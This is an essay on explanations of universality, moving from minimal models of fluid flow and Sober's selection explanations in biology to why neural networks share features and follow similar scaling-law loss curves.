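Batterman and Rice used a different example to argue that explanations of this kind are a distinct type. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Engineers apply them to water, air and oil, changing only a few numbers such as the density and the viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing). The equations have no terms for molecules. Water flowing slowly and steadily through a pipe moves fastest in the middle and not at all at the wall, and a graph of its speed across the pipe is a parabola. A more viscous fluid under the same pressure flows more slowly, but its graph is still a parabola.

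A *lattice gas automaton* is a computer model that imitates this behavior with very little physics. Particles sit on a flat grid where each site has six neighbors, and each particle has one of six directions of motion. At each time step, every particle moves one site in its direction. If particles collide so that their momenta cancel, as in a head-on collision, they all turn by 60 degrees. Molecules in a real fluid are not confined to a grid or to six directions. Yet when Leo Kadanoff, Guy McNamara and Gianluigi Zanetti simulated flow through a channel in 1989 and averaged over many particles, the momentum followed a parabola across the channel.

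Batterman and Rice call this a *minimal model*, a deliberate caricature that reproduces the large-scale behavior of a class of systems. They say it shares three features with real fluids: *locality* (each particle affects only those close to it), *conservation* (collisions change neither the number of particles nor their total momentum), and *symmetry* (the fluid behaves the same way in every direction).

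The grid's symmetry matters. On a square grid, where particles move in only four directions, collisions are still local and conserve momentum, but the model no longer gives ordinary fluid flow. To derive the large-scale equations, physicists have to add up powers of the cosines of the angles between the flow and the grid's directions. The squares add up to 2 on the square grid and 3 on the hexagonal one, whichever way the fluid flows. The fourth powers add up to 9/4 on the hexagonal grid for every direction of flow, but on the square grid they add up to 2 if the fluid flows along a grid line and 1 if it flows diagonally. Averaging over more sites does not remove this difference, so even at large scales the fluid's behavior depends on its direction.

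A real fluid can fall outside the class for a similar reason. Povich mentions liquid crystals, whose molecules are often shaped like rods. The rods tend to line up, which gives the liquid a preferred direction, so the unmodified Navier–Stokes equations do not describe it accurately.

Philosophers might be tempted to stop at the list of shared features and say that fluids flow alike because they all have locality, conservation and symmetry. Batterman and Rice reject this as incomplete because it leaves three questions unanswered:

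- Why are these common features necessary for the behavior?
- Why are the other details, in which the systems differ, irrelevant to it?
- Why do such different systems have these features in common?

They believe that working out the universality class answers all three questions. Coarse-graining eliminates the irrelevant details and, as a by-product, reveals the features that the members share. On their account, the lattice gas is explanatory because of a demonstration that it belongs to the same class as water, not because it resembles water in a few respects.

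Their other example is Ronald Fisher's 1930 explanation of why many species produce about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male will on average have more offspring than a newborn female, so parents with a hereditary tendency to produce sons will have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce, and the same reasoning applies if females are scarce. Equal numbers result as long as raising a son takes as much food and effort as raising a daughter. If raising a son took twice as much, the stable outcome would be two daughters for every son.

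Povich observes that Batterman and Rice do not say what would take the place of renormalization in biology. Fisher's argument may not need a substitute for it, though. The argument works because every offspring has one father and one mother, so males as a group and females as a group have the same number of offspring to share. This is true whether the animals are deer or sheep and however many mates a successful male has, so the argument already shows why those differences do not matter.

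### Whether membership is itself a common feature

Batterman and Rice's claim to have found a distinct type of explanation drew a quick reply. Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, argues that their account threatens to collapse into the kind they reject. If water flows as it does because it belongs to a universality class, then belonging to that class is what explains its flow. All the members have this property in common, since the map carries every one of them to the same fixed point. Batterman and Rice would then be citing a common feature after all, only a more abstract one than locality or symmetry. (Lange's other two objections are about how a minimal model relates to a particular system and whether an explanation must account for its own premises.)

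McKenna's reply, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, depends on what Batterman and Rice meant by a "common features account". They meant theories on which a model explains *because* it accurately represents the right features, so that the same answer covers both how accurate a model must be to explain and what makes it explanatory. McKenna grants that sharing a fixed point is a common feature in some literal sense. But it does not specify which parts of a model have to be accurate, and it explains very little without an account of how the procedure reduces each system to the details that matter.

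This makes Batterman and Rice's terminology defensible, but it turns the dispute into one about models. The class question is why water, air and oil flow alike, which they would do even if nobody had programmed a lattice gas. Rice (2020) himself separates the two issues in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*. He argues that scientists can use the existence of a universality class to justify drawing conclusions from an unrealistic model, whether or not anyone can explain why the class exists.

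Rice's example is a growth model that Murray Eden published in 1961. It begins with one occupied site on a grid and repeatedly fills a random empty site next to an occupied one. Eden had living cells in mind, but he made them identical, immortal and unable to move. Other researchers have since used the model for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of cities. The model belongs to a class named after the physicists Kardar, Parisi and Zhang, who wrote down an equation for such growth in 1986. When the growing edge is a line, as in Eden's two-dimensional model, its roughness at first increases as the cube root of time, so an edge a thousand times older is ten times as rough. When grains drop at random into separate columns, the roughness of their surface increases as the square root of time, so a surface a thousand times older is about 32 times as rough.

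Someone who measured the cube-root law in a bacterial colony would have grounds for using Eden's model to study the colony, but would not yet know why the two agree. Guggenheim was in a similar position in 1945, when he had shown that eight fluids fit one curve but did not have the renormalization group to explain why. Rice says that belonging to the same class as a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to explain something. When the question is why a class of systems shares a behavior, their membership in the same class is usually what needs explaining.

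In *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (2022), Rice extends his case to active matter (collections of things that move under their own power, such as bacteria or flocking birds). He argues that looking for a common mechanism fails here because scientists already know that the mechanisms differ. That counts against looking for a shared mechanism, but not against looking for other kinds of shared features. Water and the lattice gas also have very different mechanisms, yet both conserve momentum.

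### What the three questions add

Povich accepts that renormalization is important but denies that it provides a new kind of explanation. He considers it a method for discovering which features of a system matter. In his view, a model that represents those features correctly is explanatory because we can use it to work out what would have happened if they had been different. He also argues that renormalization alone cannot answer Batterman and Rice's three questions, and that an explanation does not need to answer them.

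Povich supports the first claim by arguing that renormalization shows *that* details are irrelevant but not *why* they are. Similarly, he says, someone could know that the cerebellum seems to make no difference to consciousness, although it contains more neurons than the cerebral cortex, and not know why. He admits that the distinction between showing *that* and showing *why* is blurry for the lattice gas.

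The distinction is blurry for sums as well. A programmer could add up thousands of random numbers, see a bell curve each time, and learn only that the shape of the original distribution makes no difference. The cumulant calculation also gives a reason why skewness disappears. Adding two draws doubles the third cumulant, but dividing the sum by √2 reduces it by a factor of 2.83, so each step leaves 71 per cent of it. Povich's objection therefore applies to uses of renormalization where the physicist has only a result, but not to those where the physicist has a derivation.

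Povich supports his second claim with the example of apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope. They roll because they are all roughly spherical, and properties such as color make no difference. We can explain this without working out the physics of color or asking why apples and bowling balls are both round, a question that may have no good answer. He adds that if an explanation could never cite anything that itself needed explaining, almost no explanation would succeed.

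The example is persuasive partly because everyone already knows that color does not affect rolling, but Povich's explanation still includes that claim. A list of only the objects' shared features would have to include that they are all solid and heavier than air, and it would not show which of them matter. Such a list would have the same problem for sums. Waiting times and evenly spread numbers both vary continuously and have finite variance. Coin tosses do not vary continuously, yet their sums also approach the bell curve. Only the calculation shows that continuity does not affect the result.

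Once someone has done the calculation, citing common features and showing that differences are irrelevant are mostly the same. If finite variance and independence are enough to give a bell curve, after centering and rescaling, then no further detail about the machines can prevent one. These are two ways of stating the same theorem. Franklin likewise treats them as two forms of a single type of explanation, in which one can either identify shared features and show that they are sufficient or show that the remaining differences are irrelevant.

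Lange is therefore right that members of a class share a fixed point, but this shared feature does not explain their behavior. Saying that sums of waiting times approach a bell curve because waiting times belong to the class of things whose sums do so only restates the fact. Finite variance is more useful because one can check for it before adding any numbers together, and the calculation connects it with the result.

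Batterman and Rice are right that the demonstration is essential, and the lattice gas gives them a better argument than their list suggests. Their list includes symmetry in every direction, but a hexagonal grid lacks this, since it no longer lines up with itself when turned by ten degrees. At small scales, the model and water share only *enough* symmetry, and we can tell that six directions are enough and four are too few only by working out the sums of fourth powers. The demonstration therefore determines what the common feature is in this case, rather than just certifying one we could have named in advance.

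We still need to explain why such different systems share the features that matter. Povich has the stronger argument here, because coarse-graining a fluid does not explain why it has those features. Locality holds because the forces between neutral molecules weaken rapidly with distance. An ordinary liquid is symmetric because its molecules point in all directions, and a liquid crystal lacks that symmetry because its rod-shaped molecules line up. Learning these facts requires studying molecules. But why the systems share these features is a separate question about the class, and the answer to the original question holds even if this one is left open. For example, the halving argument explains why every play of the chaos game ends up on the triangle, although it does not explain why all the players follow the midpoint rule.

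## What an explanation of the class says about one member

Once physicists have explained why a class of systems shares a behavior, they can apply the result to any single system with a short argument:

1. Every member of the class shows the behavior.
2. This system is a member of the class.
3. Therefore, this system shows the behavior.

For xenon, the behavior is that the difference in density between liquid and vapor shrinks with an exponent of about 0.33. The class is all the systems that renormalization carries to the same fixed point. The argument is valid, and if its first line counts as a law, it also has the form that Hempel required of an explanation. How much it explains about xenon depends on what we want to know.

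### Water and xenon

Water and xenon have the same exponent but very different critical temperatures, about 647 kelvin and 290 kelvin. Suppose we seal each fluid in a vessel and warm it from 8 kelvin below its critical temperature to 1 kelvin below. Its distance from the critical temperature falls to an eighth, and since (1/8)^0.33 is about 0.5, the density difference between liquid and vapour should roughly halve. It falls from about 320 to 155 kilograms per cubic metre in water and from about 1,100 to 550 in xenon.

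The exponent predicts the halving but not those four numbers or the critical temperatures. Water's critical temperature is higher than xenon's mainly because hydrogen bonds hold water molecules together, while xenon's single atoms attract each other weakly. Quantities like these, which vary between members of a universality class, are called *non-universal*.

In the Ising model, one detail can determine a non-universal quantity without affecting the exponent. The coupling J measures how strongly neighboring spins tend to align. On a simple cubic grid, the critical temperature is about 4.51 J/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. The probabilities in the model depend on J and the temperature T only through the ratio J/kT, so if we double J, the model behaves at 600 kelvin exactly as it did at 300. The critical temperature also doubles, so 600 kelvin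 is now the same fractional distance t from it as 300 was. The magnetization plotted against t therefore follows the same curve, with the same exponent. Moving the spins to a grid where each has eight neighbors instead of six raises the critical temperature to about 6.35 J/k. That change doesn't affect the exponent either, but showing why requires renormalization.

The argument also depends on xenon being a member of the class. Xenon is a member because its atoms affect each other only over short distances, it fills a three-dimensional vessel, and a single number, the density difference, is enough to describe its order. Establishing these facts requires studying xenon. If an experimenter spread xenon on a smooth surface in a layer one atom thick, it would belong to a different class, and its exponent should be close to 1/8, the value for the two-dimensional Ising model.

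Finally, the argument cannot explain why xenon differs from water, because it uses only facts that are true of both. At 400 kelvin, for example, liquid water and its vapor can coexist at the right pressure, but liquid and vapor xenon cannot coexist at any pressure.

A sample can also depart from the behavior of its class. Near the critical point, a fluid becomes so easy to compress that its own weight makes it noticeably denser at the bottom of the vessel than at the top. Only a thin layer is then at the critical density. Physicists flew xenon on the Space Shuttle in 1997 to reduce this effect. An explanation of the readings from a vessel on the ground would have to include the vessel's height, which is irrelevant to why fluids share an exponent.

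### Several things called "explaining universality"

Franklin's distinction between explaining a behavior and explaining why it is common is useful here, because people use the phrase "explaining universality" for several different tasks. A physicist might want to know:

- why xenon's density difference follows a power law at all;
- why the exponent is about 0.33 and not 1/2, as mean field theory predicts;
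- why xenon and water have the same exponent;
- why a uniaxial magnet has it too.

We could ask why xenon follows a power law, and why the exponent has the value it does, even if xenon were the only fluid in the universe. These questions are about each system separately, although the answers may be the same for all of them. The question of why xenon agrees with water, or fluids with magnets, is about the class.

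We can apply Franklin's test by imagining that all matter were confined to layers one atom thick. Xenon's exponent would then be about 1/8, so the number of dimensions is part of the explanation of its value. But water's exponent would also be about 1/8, so the two would still agree. To make them differ, we would have to confine only one of the fluids. The exponents agree because the two fluids have the *same* number of dimensions, whatever that number is, and because the differences between their molecules are irrelevant.

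A full renormalization treatment can explain both why a class shares a behavior and why one member behaves as it does. Calculating at the fixed point gives a value for the exponent, and showing that molecular details are irrelevant extends that value to every member. Someone who knew only that the details are irrelevant would know that xenon and water must have the same exponent, but wouldn't know its value.

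### Whether the model explains the fluid

Lange's first objection in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* is that shared membership in a class would make explanation run both ways. If the lattice gas, a minimal model, explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should also explain how the lattice gas behaves. Lange finds this unacceptable, because scientists never explain what a simplified model does by citing what a real system does.

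He is right that shared membership doesn't favor the model. The lattice gas program would still produce a parabola if every pipe ran dry, and water would flow as before if someone deleted the program. Two sisters may look alike because of their parents, but neither sister's face explains the other's. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks one member of a class explains another.

McKenna argues in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Batterman and Rice want to explain why many different fluids flow alike, and that their explanation is the procedure that shows the fluids' differences to be irrelevant. Since the model is not the explanation and no single fluid's behavior is what needs explaining, it makes no sense to ask which of the two has priority. McKenna gives the model a more modest role. When a crude model reproduces the flow of a real fluid, people have a reason to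 look for an explanation, since the match might be a mathematical coincidence and engineers would not know how far to trust it.

This answers the objection but departs somewhat from how Batterman and Rice describe their own view, since they call the models themselves explanatory. On McKenna's reading, only the demonstration that the details are irrelevant is explanatory, and it also explains the model's behavior.

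It is less clear what McKenna's reply means for a single fluid. McKenna denies that the minimal model explains any target system, but allows that someone who has explained the pattern might then use that explanation for particular systems. A tube of olive oil is a good test because we can explain its flow without considering any other fluid.

Let the tube have radius R and length L, with a pressure difference Δp between its ends. The oil flows slowly and steadily along the tube, and its speed v depends on the distance r from the central axis. Consider the cylinder of oil within a distance r of the axis. The pressure pushes it forward with a force of πr²Δp. The slower oil around it holds it back with a force equal to the viscosity μ, times the cylinder's surface area 2πrL, times the rate at which the speed falls with distance from the axis. Since the flow is steady, the forces balance:

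πr²Δp = 2πrLμ × (−dv/dr)

Dividing both sides by 2πrLμ gives dv/dr = −rΔp / (2μL). The oil at the wall does not move, so

v = Δp (R² − r²) / (4μL)

The graph of speed across the tube is a parabola. Suppose the tube is two millimetres wide and a metre long, and the pressure difference is 100 pascals, about the pressure under a centimetre of water. Water would move at 25 millimetres per second along the axis, and olive oil, which is roughly 80 times as viscous, would move at about 0.3 millimetres per second. In both fluids, the speed halfway to the wall is 75 per cent of the speed on the axis.

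The derivation explains why the oil in this tube has a parabolic profile, and it doesn't use renormalization, a lattice gas or a comparison with water. It assumes that the drag is proportional to how steeply the speed changes, but doesn't explain why that is true of oil. Lange's third objection is that such a gap doesn't make an explanation void or incomplete. In his example, a symmetry explains a fluid's behavior, though we may well still want to know why the symmetry holds.

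McKenna replies that we must be able to answer Batterman and Rice's further questions before we can use a minimal model to explain anything. That is true of an explanation that relies on the lattice gas. Someone who had only watched the program produce a parabola couldn't justifiably conclude anything about olive oil, whose molecules don't sit on a grid. But the force balance doesn't rely on the lattice gas, so McKenna's reply doesn't apply to it, and Lange is right about the single fluid.

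The class explanation accounts only for the part of the oil's behavior that it shares with the other members. It shows that if we replaced the oil's molecules with others of a different shape, the speed halfway to the wall would still be 75 per cent of the speed on the axis, as long as the new fluid stayed in the class. It doesn't give the oil's speed of 0.3 millimetres per second, because that depends on viscosity, which varies within the class. The lattice gas's viscosity, for example, depends on its collision rules.

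Even a limited conclusion about one fluid requires checking that the fluid belongs to the class. Ketchup doesn't flow until something pushes it hard enough, and in a tube its middle moves as a solid plug. An engineer who assumed that ketchup belonged with water and oil would predict the wrong velocity profile.

### Children who can read

With fluids, the features that make a system a member of the class also help produce the shared behavior. This is not true of every class. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a well-known example in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Suppose all the children in a room, including Sam, can read, because someone tested them at the door and admitted only those who could.

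Suppose a person at the door of a room admits only children who can read. Every child in the room can read, and Sam is in the room, so Sam can read. This argument is valid, its premises are true, and it would be a sensible way to find out whether Sam can read without asking him. But it doesn't explain why he can. He can read because somebody taught him. If the person at the door had admitted only children who could not read, Sam would be outside, but he would still be able to read.

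The admission rule does explain why the room contains no child who can't read. The children's histories would show how Sam learned from his grandmother and how Alice learned at school, but not why children who had never learned were missing from the room. A *selection explanation* like this one answers a class question by citing how members were admitted or kept. It differs from the explanation of the critical exponent because changing the admission rule would not affect Sam's ability to read, whereas changing the number of dimensions would change xenon's exponent.

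Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, makes the same point with the example of Rose, who strongly prefers blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes rather than brown, but it doesn't explain why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes rather than brown. He had blue eyes before they met and would have had them whatever her preference.

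### Natural selection

Sober thought that explanations by natural selection have the same limit. In an example of Darwin's, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread. On Sober's view, this explains why most wolves in the population now have long legs, but not why any particular wolf does. That wolf has long legs because it inherited certain genes from its parents and then developed normally.

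Philosophers call this the *Negative View*, and Karen Neander was among the first to attack it. She argued that natural selection does more than a reading test at the door, because selection is cumulative. The test picks out children who can already read and has no effect on whether anyone else learns. Natural selection changes which animals reproduce, and so what later mutations have to build on.

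Suppose an improvement to the eye requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, and a million animals are born in each generation. If only ten newborns per generation inherit the first mutation, one of them will also acquire the second on average once every 100,000 generations. But if the first mutation is useful by itself, selection can spread it to the whole population. All million newborns then inherit it, and on average one per generation acquires the second. Selection for the first mutation has made the combination arise 100,000 times as often. A complex eye requires many such steps, so without selection the genes for it would almost certainly never have existed, and no animal could have inherited them.

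This is a good explanation of why complex eyes exist at all, and the door example has no counterpart to it. Whether it also explains why one particular animal has a complex eye depends on what would have happened to that animal if selection had gone differently. The animal might have been born to other parents and had a simpler eye, or it might never have been born, and other animals with simpler eyes would have lived instead.

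The Negative View depends on the second answer, and many of its defenders rely on *origin essentialism*, the doctrine that an organism could not have had parents other than its actual ones. Mohan Matthen and others object that a scientific account of selection shouldn't depend on everyday intuitions about identity. Witteveen answers that if these critics drop the doctrine, they need to say which other animals could have been a given wolf's parents and show that a change in selection could cause the wolf to be born to them. He finds that no one has begun to do this.

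Bence Nanay tried to avoid the problem by keeping the parents fixed. Where food is limited, an animal's mother may have survived to breed only because its uncle, who lacked some useful trait, died. The animal inherited the trait from its mother, so Nanay concluded that selection against the uncle helps explain why the animal has it. But if the uncle had lived and the mother had starved, the animal would not have existed, with or without the trait. Asking why it has one trait *rather than* another presupposes that it exists and has one or the other, so the mother's survival can explain why the animal exists without explaining which trait it has.

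Tim Lewens described a case that fits the Negative View less well. Some traits develop normally only if enough of an animal's neighbors have a certain trait. For example, a young bird might learn its song properly only if most of the adults around it sing that song. If selection keeps such adults common, it helps to explain why this bird sings as it does. Witteveen classifies this as a developmental explanation in which selection plays a part. This classification is consistent with the Negative View, but it implies that the make-up of a population can be among the causes of one member's trait. In Sober's example, this would be like Sam learning to read from the other children after he entered the room.

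Part of the disagreement is about what to call natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a "focused" use of the term, for one element of Darwin's process, from a "capacious" use that covers the whole cycle, including variation and inheritance. Sober's claim is plausible in the focused sense, where selection among wolves is only the effect of leg length on the number of offspring. The capacious sense also includes the inheritance of long legs, which everyone agrees is part of why a particular wolf has them. Neander's argument also depends on mutation and inheritance between rounds of selection, so it fits the capacious sense best.

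Witteveen concludes that the Negative View survives all these objections. He treats Jonathan Birch's argument about what makes a contrastive explanation good as the most serious, since no earlier defender had answered it convincingly, and he offers his own answer. Philosophers had by then argued about natural selection for 35 years without disputing the room example. Sober's critics accept that merely sorting individuals who already have a trait doesn't explain why any of them has it, and they deny only that natural selection is mere sorting.

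Natural selection can explain why a population has a mix of traits without explaining why an individual has one trait rather than another. In some of the flowers Darwin studied, such as the primrose, each plant has one of two forms, with the reproductive parts at different heights. Darwin thought the difference in height encouraged plants of different forms to cross with each other, which benefits both. Selection therefore explains why a meadow contains both forms, but it can't explain why one plant has the long form while its neighbor has the short one, because the same explanation applies to both plants. To explain that difference, a botanist would have to look at which genes each plant inherited.

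### A test for claims of shared behavior

When someone claims to explain why many systems behave alike, we can ask what the claim predicts if a given detail changes. The table gives five invented claims, each of a different kind, about the ten image classifiers that all developed a unit responding to curves.

| Kind of claim | Example | Prediction when a detail changes |
|---|---|---|
| Report | All ten networks have a curve unit. | None, except by extrapolation from the ten. |
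| Common-feature explanation | All ten trained on photographs full of curved edges, and such training is enough to produce the unit. | Any change that leaves the photographs alone also leaves the unit in place. If the curved edges are necessary too, removing them removes the unit. |
| Irrelevance demonstration | A derivation shows that, for this architecture and these photographs, the starting weights do not affect whether a curve unit forms. | A new seed still gives a curve unit. With another architecture or other photographs, it might not. |
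| Selection explanation | The laboratory trained forty networks and kept the ten that had a curve unit. | Dropping the rule lets in networks without the unit. The original ten stay as they are. |
| Account of one case | In the third network, the curve unit grew out of a unit that happened to respond weakly to edges at the start. | Changing that unit's starting weights changes how, or whether, the third network forms a curve unit. The other nine are unaffected. |

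Several of these claims could be true together. A common-feature explanation and an irrelevance demonstration may even state the same result, as they did for sums of random numbers. But a selection explanation and an irrelevance demonstration lead to very different expectations about the next network trained. If the laboratory kept ten networks out of forty, a network trained from a new seed has about a one in four chance of developing a curve unit. If the starting weights make no difference, every new network will develop one.

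A researcher could therefore train five new networks and keep all of them, whatever they contain. If the selection explanation is right, the chance that all five have a curve unit is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. If all five have one, she can be fairly confident that the original ten networks did not agree only because of which networks the laboratory kept. She would then have observed the agreement in fifteen networks instead of ten, but would still need to find out why the seed makes no difference.

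## Why different networks follow similar loss curves

A network's loss is easier to study than its curve units because it is a single number that researchers can record throughout training. Simon and colleagues want to build a theory, *learning mechanics*, around such quantities. It would start from the equations of training and predict coarse measurements such as the loss, much as statistical mechanics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They expect it to work alongside interpretability, which studies the mechanisms inside trained networks and which they compare to biology.

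They expect a simple theory partly because behavior common to many networks should depend mainly on features that all of those networks have. This has the form of a common-feature explanation but does not yet name the feature. It's a sensible guide to where to look, but it can fail. The five friends who all rolled a 2 first had nothing in common that caused it. Systems can also agree because their differences cancel out. An aluminium rod 1.3 centimetres thick buckles at about the same load as an equally long steel rod one centimetre thick, because its extra thickness makes up for its lower stiffness.

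Simon and colleagues also remark that universal phenomena have appeared more often as deep learning grew in scale and converged on best practices. The convergence on best practices could contribute in two ways. Researchers who copy each other's architectures and settings give their networks more features in common, which again suggests a common-feature explanation. Researchers also abandon recipes that train badly, so the networks left to compare have already been filtered by how well they train, which suggests a selection explanation.

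In a footnote, they compare universality in deep learning to renormalization and to convergent evolution, in which species that solve similar problems find similar solutions. The two analogies suggest different explanations. Under renormalization, the differences between systems shrink even without selection among them, whereas convergent evolution depends on poorly adapted organisms leaving fewer offspring.

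The standard graphs involve some selection. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) defines the loss for a given network size and amount of data as the lowest loss from a sweep over settings such as the learning rate. Each point on the graph is therefore the best of several runs. Plotting every run would add worse ones without changing the loss of any run already on the graph. Selection explains why badly tuned networks are missing, but not why the well-tuned ones lie on a smooth curve.

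### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* gives a network's final loss as a function of its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. The loss here is usually the test loss, which researchers measure on examples that the network did not train on. For a network with N weights, the law often has the form

L(N) = L₀ + A / N^α

L₀ is the *floor*, which the loss approaches as the network grows. A is the *prefactor*, and α is the exponent.

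Suppose the floor is 2, the exponent is 0.3, and a network with a million weights has a loss of 3. Making the network ten times larger halves the part of the loss above the floor, because 10^−0.3 is about 0.5. Networks with 10 million, 100 million and a billion weights have losses of about 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125.

Anyone who compares exponents has to allow for the floor. If we ignored it and calculated an exponent from the ratio of successive losses, we would get 0.08 from the first two networks and 0.02 from the last two. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about an exponent just because they fitted their curves differently.

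Simon and colleagues say that laws of this kind hold within a family of architectures, but that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They suspect that the data largely determine the exponent, but that the architecture and the learning rule may also matter.

### An exponent from the data

The most common proposal is that the power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. We can derive one in a simple case where a model has to reproduce images with very many pixels.

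Some patterns of light and dark vary a lot from one image to the next, such as the overall brightness or how much lighter the top is than the bottom. Others, such as a fine checkerboard, hardly vary. The *covariance matrix* of the images records how each pair of pixels varies together. Its *eigenvectors* are patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated with each other, and the *eigenvalue* of each pattern is its variance. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next largest, and so on, and suppose that they fall as a power of their rank:

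λᵢ = c / i^(1+a)

where c and a are positive constants. A model of size N captures the first N patterns perfectly and ignores the rest. Its average squared error is then the variance it has missed, which for large N is close to an integral:

Σ_{i>N} λᵢ ≈ ∫_N^∞ c x^−(1+a) dx = (c/a) N^−a

The error falls as a power of the model's size, and the exponent *a* comes from the data. With *a* = 0.3, each tenfold increase in size halves the error. A model that captures 100 patterns misses 21 per cent of the total variance, one that captures 1,000 misses 11 per cent, and one that captures 10,000 misses 5 per cent.

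Suppose a less efficient model of size N captures only the first N/2 patterns. Its error is 2^0.3 times as large, or about 23 per cent larger, at every size, so the prefactor changes but the exponent stays the same. If the model captured only the first √N patterns, however, the exponent would drop to 0.15, and a tenfold increase in size would remove only 29 per cent of the error. If it captured patterns in random order, the error would not follow a power law, because capturing half of the patterns would on average remove half of the error.

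The derivation therefore covers the class of models that capture patterns in order of variance, with the number of patterns proportional to the model's size. It is an irrelevance demonstration for this class because it shows that no other difference between two such models changes the exponent. It doesn't show that real networks belong to the class. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that rigorous scaling theory has progressed from linear models to shallow networks that learn their own features. The theory has not reached *transformers*, the architecture behind current language models, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions.

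### Exponent, prefactor and floor

The exponent in this derivation resembles the critical exponent of a fluid, because models with different efficiencies share it. Two different models trained on the same images have the same exponent because both capture patterns in order and in proportion to their size. Explaining why the exponent is 0.3 for one of them also requires the value of *a* in those images.

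Franklin's test separates these questions again. If we trained all the models on images with *a* = 0.5, all their exponents would change to 0.5 and the models would still agree. To make them disagree, we would have to change the images for only some of the models, or change how some models learn. The derivation thus explains why models trained on the same data agree, and it predicts that models trained on data with different values of *a* will disagree.

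The prefactor is more like a critical temperature. It depends on the model's efficiency and the scale of the data, so explaining its value means explaining a single system. The prefactor may matter more than the exponent to someone choosing between two designs. With an exponent of 0.3, lowering the prefactor by 20 per cent reduces the loss above the floor by about as much as doubling the number of weights.

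Another question about the class is why different networks' loss curves should share a floor, and this one is easy to answer. The loss of a language model is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If every next word were a fair choice between two, no model could get its average loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. This limit holds for any architecture, so very large networks with unlimited data should approach the same floor on the same text if they can learn it. In a real experiment, the fitted floor also includes error from whatever the experimenter held constant. For example, a graph of loss against network size levels off at a higher loss when training data are scarce.

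### Language and data

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive an exponent for real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They use two facts about how language depends on distance, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). First, the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^−β. Second, knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its limit roughly as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens.

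A correlation estimated from P tokens of text has a random error of about 1/√P. The data can therefore reveal correlations only out to the distance n* at which n*^−β is about as small as 1/√P, so

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If a network makes good use of everything within that distance and uses nothing beyond it, its loss exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n*^(−γ), and therefore to P^(−γ/(2β)).

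On a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. On Wikipedia articles, they measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore reduce the loss above the floor by about 35 per cent for the stories and 28 per cent for Wikipedia. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on both collections and LLaMA-style transformers on the stories, and found losses consistent with these exponents.

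They estimated γ from how the loss of trained networks fell as the networks used more of the preceding text, rather than from the text alone. This could have made the argument circular, but they got consistent values from several designs, including two models that are not transformers. Their tests only cover distances n* up to a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences.

This is a class explanation in the physicists' sense. A network belongs to the class if it learns to use the text within distance n* faster than n* grows. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail this condition. They suggest, as an open possibility, that many deep architectures meet it and share an exponent on each dataset but have different prefactors.

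*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) describes a case where architecture, and not only depth, affects how loss improves with more data. It compares transformers with *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small filter at every position, on artificial sequences with a nested structure, like phrases within sentences. The convolutional network's loss improved faster with more data because treating all positions alike gives it access to stronger correlations.

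### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues showed that loss can follow a power law even when the data don't contain one. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, and generated sequences by walking from node to node along randomly chosen connections. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. The loss still fell as a power of the network's size, with an average exponent of about 1.03, and as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of about 0.75.

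A coin shows how this can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and we estimate p from the share of heads in D tosses. The average squared error of the estimate is

p(1 − p) / D

which is a power law with an exponent of 1. For a fair coin the error is 0.25/D, and for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time it is 0.09/D. The bias of the coin changes the prefactor but cannot change the exponent. A model that learned a random walk by counting how often each node followed each other node would also have an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 shows that their learning curves did not match this simple method.

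They also simplified language in stages, training networks on text generated by smaller and smaller language models and finally on text that reproduced only how often one word follows another. The exponent for network size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for the amount of data stayed near 0.5. Networks trained on different data can therefore share one exponent and differ in the other.

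Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that the exponents of large language models barely depend on the details of the data. Their formula for the loss is

L = c₁ / τ^(1/3) + c₂ / m + c₃ / ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures training time (roughly, the number of steps weighted by their size), m is the network's width and ℓ is its depth in layers. They think data and architecture mostly affect the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

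Each exponent has its own proposed mechanism. The 1/3 comes from *softmax*, the operation that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, learning slows as it proceeds. With an exponent of 1/3, each time this part of the loss halves, it falls sixteen times more slowly. The width term arises because networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. The depth term arises because different layers make partly independent errors, and averaging ℓ independent errors divides the squared error by ℓ.

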